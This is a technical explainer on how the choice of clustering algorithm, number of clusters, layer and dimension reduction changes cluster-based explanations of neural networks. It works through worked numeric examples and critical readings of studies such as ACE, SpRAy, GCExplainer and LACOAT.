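# How clustering choices change cluster-based explanations of models

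## What cluster-based explanations are and where clustering enters

A cluster-based explanation describes a machine-learning model, or a set of data, through groups of points that a clustering algorithm has found. Clustering groups points without using labels, so that points in the same group are similar by some measure of distance. The points can be images, cells or sentences, but more often they are the vectors of numbers that a model computes from such inputs, which occupy the model's latent space. One vector can have thousands of entries and a data set can yield millions of vectors, too many to read one at a time. An analyst can instead cluster them into, say, twenty-five groups, examine those, and conclude something like "this network recognises police vans by their tyres and the police logo".

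Before giving a cluster-based explanation, the analyst chooses a clustering algorithm and its settings, and usually keeps some of the resulting clusters and drops others. The explanation is about the clusters that remain, which together are called the grouping. Different choices can produce a different grouping, and so a different explanation, even when the model is unchanged.

### One example in six steps

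ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) shows where these choices arise. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a method for finding the visual concepts that an image classifier relies on. The paper applies ACE to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. ACE handles one class at a time, such as police vans.

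1. Obtain representations. ACE takes 50 photographs of police vans and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It resizes every segment, runs it through the network by itself and records the activations (the numbers a layer outputs) at a late layer. That makes about 7,250 vectors.
2. Reduce their dimension, if at all. Many analysts compress the vectors, sometimes down to two numbers so that they can plot them. ACE as Ghorbani and colleagues describe it has no such step.
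3. Cluster. The k-means algorithm splits the vectors into 25 groups.
4. Select clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group and discards the rest. It also drops whole groups that are very small or that come from only a few photographs. A patch of grass that recurs within one picture goes out this way, while the asphalt under nearly every van stays in.
5. Explain them. Each surviving group gets a TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors). This is the share of police-van photographs for which the network's police-van score rises when one shifts their activations in the direction of the group's. Tyres and the police logo came out as important, asphalt did not.
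6. Score the explanation. Across 100 classes, deleting the five top concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. Thirty people also had to spot the odd segment out of six, and chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts, against 97% for concepts that humans had labelled.

Clustering is one line of this list, but other steps also shape the explanation. The choice of layer and any compression determine which points count as near each other, and selection determines which clusters people see. Trimming keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, so at least six in seven play no part in the explanation. Participants saw segments that ACE had kept because they lay close to a cluster centre, so some of the coherence behind the 99% figure must come from the trimming.

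### Three families

Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells and then train a model that places each cell on a two-dimensional map. The cells form islands, which often correspond to cell types. In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) ask which genes separate one island from another. For one pair of islands, subtracting the average cell of one from that of the other left many hundreds of non-zero differences, too many to read. They instead look for a sparse translation, one small change to the inputs that moves a whole group onto another. Their method belongs to the family of explanations based on group differences in a latent space. In this family, the clusters determine what needs explaining, and the explanation is whatever separates them. Plumb and colleagues defined their groups from a plot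 of the map, so the grouping also depends on how the model placed the cells.

ACE belongs to a second family, which finds concepts by clustering activations. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, lists several successors that also cluster the activations of image segments. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) clusters whole inputs by their activations in one layer and treats each cluster as a concept. Related work covers networks that process graphs, and *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does something similar for language models, with millions or billions of activations. In this family the cluster is most of the explanation, so if a cluster mixes two things, the resulting "concept" does too.

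The third family clusters attributions. An attribution method gives every input feature a share of the credit for a prediction; for an image, the result is a heatmap. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed heatmaps for the horse pictures in a standard photo collection and clustered them with their procedure, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). SpRAy uses spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps into a graph and separates the parts that few links connect. They found four groups. The classifier attended to the horse and rider in one group, and to wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, it attended to a source tag printed on the picture; one of these groups contained portrait-format pictures and the other landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such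 a tag.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans after downsampling both the scans and the heatmaps to 2 mm resolution, which also reduces their dimension. One can also cluster the examples that a model gets wrong into groups of similar errors.

### What the algorithms optimise

k-means takes a number k and looks for k centres that make one quantity small: the sum, over all points, of the squared distance to the nearest centre. It begins with k guesses, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The end state can depend on the guesses, which is why *Cluster Paths* (2025), a method that tracks inputs through clusters in successive layers, uses ten random restarts. The user must set k, the starting procedure and the scaling of the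 features. The groups always come out convex, with straight boundaries between them. Their centres can also mislead. As *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, the mean of many activations need not be anything the model ever produces, so an analyst who interprets the centre may be interpreting a point that corresponds to no input.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left, which produces a tree. The linkage defines which groups count as closest once they hold several points, so it determines what each merge optimises. Single linkage joins the groups with the smallest gap between any two members. Ward's linkage joins the pair whose union adds least to the k-means sum of squares. Each merge is the best available at that step and cannot be undone, so the finished tree need not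 be the best by any overall measure. The user chooses the distance, the linkage and where to cut the tree, either by number of groups or by maximum distance. Neural-Backed Decision Trees, one of the methods in the *Concept Embedding Analysis* review, use this kind of clustering to get a hierarchy of concepts.

Density-based clustering looks for crowded regions. The best-known version, DBSCAN, takes a radius and a minimum count from the user. A point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other share a cluster, and other points within the radius of a core point join its cluster. DBSCAN labels the remaining points as noise. It does not minimise a sum of distances. The number of clusters depends on the settings and the data, and can be one or zero. HDBSCAN considers all density levels instead of fixing a radius, and keeps the clusters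 that persist over a wide range of levels. Its main setting is therefore a minimum cluster size. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* uses HDBSCAN.

K-means divides data into groups even when the data has none. For example, the points 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 on a line are evenly spaced, so they form no natural groups. With k = 2, the best k-means solution is 1–5 and 6–10, which reduces the within-cluster sum of squares from 82.5 to 20. With k = 3, the sum can fall to 9. The k-means objective does not account for whether there are gaps between groups, and adding a centre never increases the lowest achievable sum. K-means returns exactly as many groups as the user requests, whether or not they are meaningful, which *Cluster LOCO* (He and Allen, 2026) gives as a reason why clustering results are hard to trust.

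DBSCAN with a radius of 1 and a minimum count of three (including the point itself) puts all ten points in one cluster. With a radius of 0.9, it labels all ten as noise. Neither setting splits the points into groups, but the change shows that the result can depend heavily on the radius. Single linkage makes every merge at distance 1, so the tree shows that no cut is better than another, but an analyst who asks for two groups without looking at the tree will still get two.

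### Measuring agreement between two clusterings

Two algorithms, or two runs of one algorithm, can divide the same points differently. *TopoMap* (2025), a method for mapping a classifier's test inputs, reports that changing the representation or the clustering algorithm can produce very different maps. The usual measure of such differences is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It compares how two clusterings treat each pair of points, so it does not matter if one run's "group 1" is another run's "group 2". He and Allen mention this as an advantage over error rates, which require matching the labels first.

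Let A be the number of pairs that share a group in the first clustering, B the number that share a group in the second, S the number that do so in both, and N the number of all pairs. If membership were random and the group sizes stayed as they are, S would on average be E = A × B / N. The index is then

ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E).

It equals 1 for identical clusterings and is about 0 for chance agreement. It can fall below 0.

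Six points can be grouped as {a,b,c}, {d,e,f} or as {a,b}, {c,d,e,f}. They form N = 15 pairs. The first clustering keeps A = 3 + 3 = 6 pairs together, and the second keeps B = 1 + 6 = 7. Four pairs (ab, de, df and ef) are together in both. So E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32.

That value is low even though only c moved, because c belongs to five of the fifteen pairs, and its move changed whether the two points in each of those pairs share a cluster. In a set of 600 points split evenly in two, the same single move leaves the ARI at 0.993. A reader therefore needs the number of points alongside the ARI. It also helps to know which points changed cluster, because the ARI over the whole data set can be high even when one small group has been completely reshuffled, and the explanation may be about that group.

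### True of the clusters, or true of the model?

On the ten evenly spaced points, one can explain the k-means result perfectly. The method comes from Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*. They take a finished clustering, leave it as it is, and ask why a given point x landed in its group. Suppose that group has mean m and a rival group has mean m′. The evidence for m over m′ is the difference in squared distance, ‖x − m′‖² − ‖x − m‖². The squares of x cancel, and what is left is a weighted sum of the features of x plus a constant:

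2(m − m′)·x + ‖m′‖² − ‖m‖².

A single linear layer can compute this for every competing cluster. A second layer then takes a smoothed minimum, because x belongs to a cluster only if it fits that cluster better than the nearest competing one. Together, the two layers express the clustering as a small neural network, without any retraining. Kauffmann and colleagues then apply layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that attributes the output score to the input features by propagating it backward through the layers.

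For the points on the line, the upper group has mean 8 and the lower group has mean 3, so the formula gives 10x − 55, which is positive exactly when x is above 5.5. The explanation "The point 7 is in the upper group because it lies above 5.5" is correct, complete and easy to check. But it is close to worthless as a statement about the data, because nothing in the data changes at 5.5.

Whether an explanation is true of the given clusters is a separate question from whether those clusters reveal anything about the model or the data. Most of the tests that Kauffmann and colleagues run address the first question. On images of handwritten digits, they replace the most relevant pixels first and measure how fast the evidence for the cluster falls. Their method does better than two gradient-based alternatives that need little compute. It does worse than two that need a lot, which have an advantage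 because the test uses their reference point. The researchers fixed the clusters to the ten digit classes beforehand, so this experiment did not test whether the clusters were any good.

When Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 mailing lists, the clusters matched the lists badly, with a purity of 45% (purity measures how far each cluster keeps to a single label). They argue that the clusters were still sensible, because messages from different lists were grouped together based on words like "evidence", "court" and "warrant". They may be right, and mailing lists are not the only reasonable way to sort messages, but a few well-chosen messages are not enough to show that the clusters are sensible. The same paper clusters the activations of an image network, VGG16, with k = 8, and *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent* (2026) follows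 it in using the same algorithm and the same k. Heatmaps can be entirely faithful to those eight clusters even if the network has three or three hundred kinds of feature in that layer.

Biologists often interpret a cluster of cells through the genes whose activity differs between clusters. He and Allen point out that a feature can differ between clusters without having produced them. For example, gene X can be more active in one cluster even if the algorithm would have drawn the same clusters without it.

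One way to connect clusters to a model is to test how well they predict its output. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, replaced an image classifier with a simple one whose only input is which clusters an image falls into at several of the original's layers. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, the two classifiers gave the same prediction for 92.3% of test images. On CIFAR-100, with 20 broader categories as the classes, they matched on 61%. The clusters therefore captured most of the information the CIFAR-10 network used, but much less for the CIFAR-100 network.

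Even high agreement does not show how the model gets from input to output. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) classify clustering as a compressive and testable explanation, but not a causal one, because it does not trace those steps. Intervening on the input comes closer to a causal explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, and the classifier's horse score fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. These results do not depend on how the classifier's heatmaps are clustered.

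The tag had already shown up in individual heatmaps before they clustered anything. For a second classifier, a deep neural network, clustering revealed a shortcut that manual inspection had missed. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the image border, and using a different kind of padding strongly changed its output. SpRAy does not always find such shortcuts. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used it to label groups of images for methods that correct shortcuts, and found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when one group was very rare.

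## Choosing the representation and the clustering algorithm

The concepts an analyst presents are sets of points that scored well under the clustering algorithm's objective, given the distances between their vectors. The choice of vectors and objective therefore shapes the concepts before anyone looks at a cluster.

### How the objective and the distances interact

Suppose twenty points lie in two parallel rows, one at y = 0 and the other at y = 3, with points at x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 in each row. K-means with k = 2 splits them into a left half and a right half, although most people would describe them as two rows. It does so because the left-right split has a within-cluster sum of squares of 85, compared with 165 for the split by row. DBSCAN with a radius of 1 and a minimum count of three returns the two rows, as does single linkage, because neighbours within a row are 1 apart and the rows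 are 3 apart.

A k-means concept is a set of points that resemble their average. DBSCAN instead forms a concept by linking close neighbours into a chain, so points at opposite ends of the chain may have little in common.

Changing the distances can change the clusters just as much. Suppose the analyst first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, a routine step. The sum of squared distances to the cluster means is then 20 for the split by row and 24.8 for the split into halves, so k-means now finds the rows.

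Dimension reduction also changes distances. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those, which can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. In the example, x has a variance of 8.25 and y has 2.25, so PCA with one component keeps x and drops y. The two rows then lie on top of each other, and no algorithm can separate them. Dropping directions does little harm when they contain mostly noise, but the model may rely on a direction with low variance.

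t-SNE and UMAP, the usual methods for plotting activations, do not try to preserve distances. Both work out which points are close neighbours and then arrange all the points in a few dimensions, usually two, so that neighbours stay together. They adapt to the local density, so tight and loose groups can come out about equally crowded, and the width of the gap between two islands on the map says little about the original distance. K-means then minimises squared distances that are partly a product of the mapping. DBSCAN depends on density and gaps, which are the properties that t-SNE and UMAP alter most.

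The distances between inputs also change from layer to layer, because each layer computes new vectors. Layers near the output tend to place inputs together when the model gives them the same answer. For example, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, found that after they fine-tuned the language model BERT to label parts of speech, many more clusters in its upper layers matched a single part of speech. Clustering only the last layer will mostly produce concepts that resemble the model's output classes.

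### The GCExplainer experiments

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) varied the layer, the reduction and the algorithm together in *GCExplainer*, which adapts ACE to graph neural networks. These networks take a graph of nodes and edges as input, and each layer updates a node's vector by combining it with its neighbours' vectors. The networks tested were small, with three to seven such layers. The method clusters the nodes' activations and shows the nodes nearest each cluster centre with the surrounding part of the graph. They proposed k-means on raw activations and tried the other combinations to check that choice.

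Their main test case, BA-Shapes, is an artificial graph of 700 nodes. A random base network accounts for 300 of them. The other 400 form 80 "houses", each with one top node, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes. The network has to classify every node as base, top, middle or bottom. Because an edge attaches each house to the base, a house also has a near side and a far side. Magister and colleagues listed eight concepts they expected to find, such as "bottom node on the far side", and counted how many of them turned up among the clusters. For k-means the counts were:

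| Activations | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| PCA | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| t-SNE | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| UMAP | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN recovered none of the eight in any of the twenty combinations. According to Magister and colleagues, both algorithms grouped nodes from the same house, while k-means grouped nodes with the same role in different houses.

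Whether that counts as a failure depends on the question. A cluster of nodes from a single house doesn't show what the network has learned about houses in general, but it does show that the network's activations keep individual houses apart, at least in part. All eight concepts on the list are roles, so a grouping by house could only score zero.

Magister and colleagues credit the success of k-means to its objective, which minimises the variance within clusters. This cannot fully explain the result, because their agglomerative clustering used Ward's linkage, which also keeps that variance low, one merge at a time. The number of clusters may also explain it. For k-means, they tried values of k from 5 to 30 and chose 10 because larger values gave redundant concepts. For agglomerative clustering, they estimated the number from the tree at each layer. For DBSCAN, they set the radius from the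 range of the activations and the minimum count from the number of motifs in the graph. They warn that the algorithms therefore formed different numbers of clusters, which affects the results. An algorithm that makes many small clusters will tend to split one role across several of them.

The same experiments lead to a different conclusion when the measure is completeness, defined here as the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts a node's class from its cluster alone. The BA-Shapes network has three convolutional layers, which combine information from neighboring nodes, followed by a linear layer that produces the prediction.

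| Layer and activations | k-means | Agglomerative | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional, raw | 0.964 | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Last convolutional, PCA | 0.869 | 0.949 | 0.898 |
| Last convolutional, t-SNE | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.934 |
| Last convolutional, UMAP | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| Linear, raw | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.898 |
| Linear, PCA | 0.949 | 0.956 | 0.883 |
| Linear, t-SNE | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.898 |
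| Linear, UMAP | 0.796 | 0.781 | 0.964 |

On the raw activations of the linear layer, k-means scores highest and DBSCAN lowest. After UMAP, DBSCAN scores highest, matching k-means' earlier score, and the other two fall below 0.8. Magister and colleagues kept a fifth of the data for testing, about 140 nodes, so some gaps in the table are tiny. The difference between 0.964 and 0.949, for example, is two nodes. The drop from 0.964 to 0.796 is more than twenty nodes, which is too many to attribute to chance.

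The number of groups affects the score about as much as any other choice in the table. With k = 5, 10 and 15, k-means on raw activations scored 0.810, 0.964 and 0.956. Reducing k from 10 to 5 lowers the k-means score as much as applying t-SNE before clustering does.

Agglomerative clustering scored 0.949 for completeness on the linear layer, so most of its groups there must have kept the roles of house nodes apart. If every cluster were one complete house, the best guess for its nodes would be "middle" or "bottom", which is right for two nodes in five. Even with every base node correct, completeness could then reach only about (300 + 160) / 700, or 0.66. A cluster that holds just the two bottom nodes of one house would fit both the high score and the finding about houses, because it predicts "bottom" perfectly but is useless as a general concept. On the first layer's raw activations, however,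 both agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN scored 0.431, roughly what one gets by calling every node a base node.

Magister and colleagues used a second score, purity, to catch groups that predict the class but make poor concepts. It takes the three examples nearest the cluster centre and counts the edits needed to turn one piece of graph into another, so 0 means identical and lower is better. They did not compute it for pieces with more than 15 nodes. (This differs from the label-based purity mentioned earlier, where higher is better.)

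On BA-Grid, where three-by-three grids replace the houses, k-means and agglomerative clustering differ little in completeness. In the fourth layer, both reached 1.000 on raw activations and after every kind of reduction, except that k-means scored 0.917 after UMAP. Magister and colleagues inspected the groups and judged the agglomerative ones impure and harder to reason about. They could compute a purity score for k-means in ten of the twenty combinations and for agglomerative clustering in only two, because the examples in the other combinations were too large. They take such large examples as a sign that the clusters had captured the base network, which is of no interest in this task.

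Completeness and purity favor different algorithms most clearly on Tree-Cycles, a tree with rings attached. In all sixteen combinations of layer and reduction, agglomerative clustering matches or beats k-means on completeness, while k-means has better purity.

The purity results for DBSCAN are less trustworthy. Its sixteen entries for Tree-Cycles, including the missing ones, are identical to those for the same layers of BA-Shapes. Two different data sets would be very unlikely to give identical results by chance, so at least one column was probably copied by mistake.

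A similar problem appears on REDDIT-BINARY, a set of real discussion threads of two types. K-means scored between 0.924 and 0.969 on the raw activations of the convolutional layers, and between 0.286 and 0.571 after PCA. With two classes, 0.286 is worse than random guessing. The scores after PCA are weak evidence against it, because many of them are close to simple fractions such as 2/7 and 4/7, which suggests that they were computed on very few test items.

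Magister and colleagues favour k-means on raw activations. Their purity scores and counts support k-means for finding roles that recur across a graph, although it achieved its best count after reduction with t-SNE or UMAP. The evidence for using raw activations is weaker, and they note that the best reduction depends on the data set.

### Does similar accuracy mean similar concepts?

In contrast to these results, Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025), in *DCBM*, found that changing the clustering algorithm had almost no effect. They build concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that predict the class only from a list of concept scores. To get the concepts, they cut training images into regions with a segmentation or detection model, embed the regions with CLIP (a network that maps images and text into a shared space), and cluster the embeddings. The centre of each cluster serves as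 a concept, and a linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

They compared k-means with hierarchical clustering at 1,024 clusters each, using twelve ways of proposing regions, three versions of CLIP and three data sets. The two accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other in about nine of ten comparisons. For example, with regions from the segmentation model SAM2 and the smallest version of CLIP, hierarchical clustering reached 61.15% and k-means 61.44% on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species. The largest gap was also on CUB, where hierarchical clustering reached 57.84% and k-means 65.43%. But another table in the paper lists 57.82% for k-means with the same regions, version of CLIP and number of clusters, so the gap looks like an error.

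Prasse and colleagues did not measure how far the two clusterings overlap, and the accuracies cannot stand in for that. The reason lies in how the model computes its scores. Write f(x) for the embedding of image x and c_j for the centre of cluster j. The score of concept j is ⟨f(x), c_j⟩ / ‖c_j‖², where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The linear layer multiplies each score by a weight w_j and adds them up, which gives

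Σ w_j ⟨f(x), c_j⟩ / ‖c_j‖² = ⟨f(x), v⟩, with v = Σ w_j c_j / ‖c_j‖².

Each class therefore amounts to one vector v, built from the centres. If the centres span the whole embedding space, v can be any vector in it, so every such set of centres allows the same predictions. CLIP embeddings have between 512 and 1,024 entries in the versions used here, so 1,024 centres, or even 1,024 random vectors, will nearly always span the space or come close.

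In practice the choice of centres still has some influence, because training stops after 200 passes through the data and a penalty keeps the weights small. When Prasse and colleagues represented the same k-means clusters by their mean instead of their median, accuracy on CUB fell from 57.62% to 48.64% in one setting, a far larger change than they saw from switching algorithms. Similar accuracy shows that both sets of centres give a linear classifier usable coordinates, but one set could still contain a concept, such as red beaks, that the other lacks. On BA-Grid, k-means and agglomerative clustering both scored 1.000, although their groups looked quite different.

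For PCA, Prasse and colleagues did compare the clusterings themselves. They reduced the embeddings to 100 dimensions before clustering and measured agreement with the clusters from the full embeddings using normalised mutual information (NMI), another index that equals 1 for identical clusterings. The clusters stayed broadly the same, and accuracy on CUB hardly changed (61.2% with PCA and 61.4% without, for instance). This is better evidence for PCA than accuracy alone would be. However, NMI, unlike the ARI, has no correction for chance and tends to rise with the number of clusters, so high values at 1,024 or 2,048 clusters are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear.

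*Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (Zhao and Mac Aodha, 2025) adds density-based algorithms to the comparison. The user names a criterion, such as colour or species, and a language model proposes attributes that might be relevant. CLIP scores every image on every attribute, and an algorithm clusters the scores. Zhao and Mac Aodha measured accuracy using the matching of clusters to true labels that gave the highest score. On CUB, k-means reached 57.8%, DBSCAN 54.7% and HDBSCAN 56.9%. When they clustered artificial scenes by shape, the accuracies were 76.4%, 73.5% and 75.9%, in the same order.

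K-means had an advantage here because Zhao and Mac Aodha gave it the true number of clusters. They conclude that their method also works when the number is unknown, and HDBSCAN's results support this. But the space itself may suit k-means. The language model revises its attributes over several rounds to raise the silhouette score, which rewards compact, well-separated clusters, and the standard version of the method runs k-means in every round. An elongated cluster that DBSCAN could find would score badly and might disappear during the search.

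The attributes made more difference than the algorithm. Accuracy on CUB rose from 46.7% after one round of search to 57.8% after fifteen. The best and worst algorithms differed by about three points.

The scenes also show why there is rarely a single "correct" clustering. An analyst can sort the same pictures by texture, shape, colour or number of objects, and each grouping is valid for a different question. The choice of representation partly determines which grouping the algorithm produces.

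### Comparisons on language-model activations

Much cluster-based work on language models follows a procedure from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022). The procedure takes the vectors that BERT computes for each word in context and groups each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters, using agglomerative clustering with Ward's linkage. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same procedure in LACOAT, its method for explaining individual predictions.

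Agglomerative clustering scales poorly because it needs the distance between every pair of points, and 245,000 word vectors form about 30 billion pairs. With 500 GB of memory, Hawasly and colleagues could use it to cluster only 220,000 to 250,000 words, so they looked for an algorithm that needs fewer computing resources and finds equally good concepts.

They fine-tuned BERT on three labelling tasks and used both algorithms to group the last-layer representations of the same words into 600 clusters. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same label. Coverage is the share of labels that have at least one such cluster.

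| Labels | Alignment, agglomerative | Alignment, k-means | Coverage, agglomerative | Coverage, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Syntactic categories | 67.2% | 70.5% | 22.6% | 23.6% |
| Semantic tags | 46.8% | 58.8% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

This comparison is fairer than the one on BA-Shapes because both algorithms use the same number of clusters. Ward's linkage and k-means also share a sum-of-squares objective, though they search differently. Hawasly and colleagues report that agglomerative clustering produces more small clusters and a longer tail of large ones than k-means, with a median cluster size of 275 words against 319. Alignment can therefore differ by twelve points even when two algorithms have the same objective and cluster count.

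Hawasly and colleagues also tried a compromise, the Leaders algorithm, which passes through the data once and merges points that lie within a set distance of an earlier point. They then ran agglomerative clustering on the merged points. On the full data sets, k-means gave the best results in most cases, but Leaders did slightly better on syntactic categories in the two layers before the last. Hawasly and colleagues suggest this is because syntactic categories are built up hierarchically. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only one task and two layers.

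All these scores measure whether clusters match labels that linguists had already defined and that the model was trained to predict. A cluster that captures something real but unnamed therefore lowers the algorithm's score.

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead test how removing a concept affects the model's output. They find the concept that the model's final representation belongs to, remove that concept's direction from the representation, and measure how much the model's confidence changes. A large change suggests that the model was using the concept. Their hierarchical method is LACOAT. Their models include RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and the larger language models Llama-2 and Qwen2.5.

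| Data set | Method | RoBERTa | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | k-means | 0.718 | 0.010 | 0.203 |
| News topics | Hierarchical | 0.722 | 0.026 | 0.196 |
| Film reviews | k-means | 0.499 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| Film reviews | Hierarchical | 0.484 | 0.041 | 0.063 |
| Toxic comments | k-means | 0.483 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| Toxic comments | Hierarchical | 0.481 | 0.080 | 0.167 |

Hierarchical clustering does best on all three data sets for Llama-2. For the other two models, the differences are small and neither method is consistently better. Changing the score can also reverse a result. On news topics with Llama-2, k-means affects confidence less than half as much as hierarchical clustering does, but when Yu and colleagues ranked the methods, k-means had the better average rank (1.19 against 1.91, where 1 is best). The advantage that Hawasly and colleagues found for k-means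 in BERT therefore does not hold for language models in general.

Yu and colleagues propose a third option, which trains a small network to re-encode the activations while learning a fixed set of reference vectors. Each activation is assigned to its nearest reference vector. This resembles k-means in a space that adapts during training, and it had the largest average effect on confidence of the three methods.

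K-means and hierarchical clustering differ much more clearly in time and memory use than in quality. K-means needed about 7 minutes and 17.5 GB of memory for 500,000 vectors from Qwen2.5. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors, used 229 GB for 200,000, and failed beyond that. The hardware differed, since k-means ran on a graphics processor, but no plausible difference in hardware would explain so large a gap.

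### Matching the algorithm to the question

K-means is a good default for finding typical patterns that recur across many inputs. It can handle millions of vectors, and it assigns a new input to the cluster with the nearest centre. Agglomerative clustering has no built-in rule for assigning new inputs, so LACOAT has to train an additional classifier to assign new words to its clusters, and that classifier makes its own mistakes.

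Agglomerative clustering is the better choice when the analyst wants to know how concepts nest inside each other, or when the items being clustered can't be meaningfully averaged. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) groups concepts by the Jaccard index, which is the number of members two sets share divided by the number of distinct members across both. K-means can't use this measure directly because the mean of several sets is not a set, whereas agglomerative clustering with average linkage needs only the distances between pairs. The paper cuts the tree at different heights in different branches and leaves some concepts unclustered, so an agglomerative method need not force every point into a group. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which groups uses of words by meaning, cuts its tree at a distance threshold instead of fixing the number of clusters.

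Density-based clustering can test whether the data contain separate groups at all, which k-means does not do. It may find that there are none. Prasse and colleagues tried DBSCAN and HDBSCAN but left them out of their comparison because both needed a lot of tuning to produce meaningful clusters. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with the HDBSCAN-based method from *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*. With the recommended settings, HDBSCAN left 73–95% of the images unclustered in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A different rule for picking clusters from HDBSCAN's tree reduced that share.

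Tuononen and colleagues mainly studied a network that decodes radio signals. On its raw activations, HDBSCAN left every sample unclustered. Running UMAP first sometimes allowed HDBSCAN to cluster all the samples, but the effect varied so erratically between layers and settings that they abandoned it. When they averaged each channel over its positions and tuned HDBSCAN to leave as few samples as possible unclustered, nearly all the samples fell into one large cluster.

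A two-dimensional map of the same activations showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This makes physical sense because conventional receivers also adapt gradually as the signal gets worse. K-means would have cut the band into pieces, and each would have looked like a coherent concept because it contained signals of similar quality.

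## Setting the number of clusters and other parameters

K-means would cut that band of radio signals into five pieces with k = 5 and into ten with k = 10, and the signals give no reason to prefer either number. Even when the data do contain separate groups, setting k too low merges distinct concepts into one cluster, and setting it too high splits one concept into several. Either error can change which concepts look important, although the model is the same.

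### What splitting and merging do to an explanation

Suppose a network relies on two concepts to recognise a class. Removing the first from all images lowers accuracy by 20 points, and removing the second lowers it by 12. With a larger k, the algorithm splits the first concept into two clusters that each cover half the images, so removing either one lowers accuracy by only about 10 points. The second concept now ranks first, and the two clusters from the more important concept rank below it.

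This calculation assumes that effects add across images, with each image containing only one of the two clusters and the errors split evenly between the two halves. It fails if the clusters occur in the same images. For example, front tyres might form one cluster and rear tyres another, with both visible in every picture. If the network can classify a picture from either tyre alone, removing one cluster doesn't lower accuracy, and tyres seem irrelevant. If it requires both, removing either cluster lowers accuracy by the full 20 points, and the tyre clusters take the top two places in the ranking.

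Splitting affects TCAV scores differently, because they depend on a concept's direction. Two halves of one concept can have similar directions and therefore similar scores. Ghorbani and colleagues found three separate ocean concepts for one class (wavy, calm and shiny water), all with similarly high scores. The split concept still ranks high, but its near-duplicates fill several places in a short list. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently, in which case the split would be informative.

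Merging concepts into one cluster can make an irrelevant concept look important. Suppose removing tyres lowers the network's score by 12 points and removing asphalt has no effect. If both are in one cluster, removing it lowers the score by 12 points, and an analyst who sees pictures of both may conclude that the network relies on asphalt.

One reason to start with a k that is slightly too large is that split concepts are easier to repair than merged ones. An analyst can join near-duplicate clusters and score the result again, but separating merged concepts requires a new clustering.

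### Minimum size, density, linkage and random seed

The minimum cluster size limits how rare a concept can be and still get its own cluster. If 30 of 1,000 images carry a watermark and the minimum is 50, those images can't form their own cluster. HDBSCAN then labels them as noise or leaves them inside a larger cluster, and the explanation omits the watermark even if the network depends on it. A minimum of 20 would allow a watermark cluster, but it would also allow more accidental clusters.

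When groups differ in density, a single density threshold can merge some and split others. For example, suppose two tight groups lie on a line, each with points 0.1 apart, and the gap between the groups is 0.5. Far away lies a loose group with points 1 apart. DBSCAN needs a radius of at least 1 to find the loose group, but that radius merges the two tight ones. A radius of 0.3 separates the tight groups but labels the loose one as noise. No single radius finds all three, which is the problem HDBSCAN addresses.

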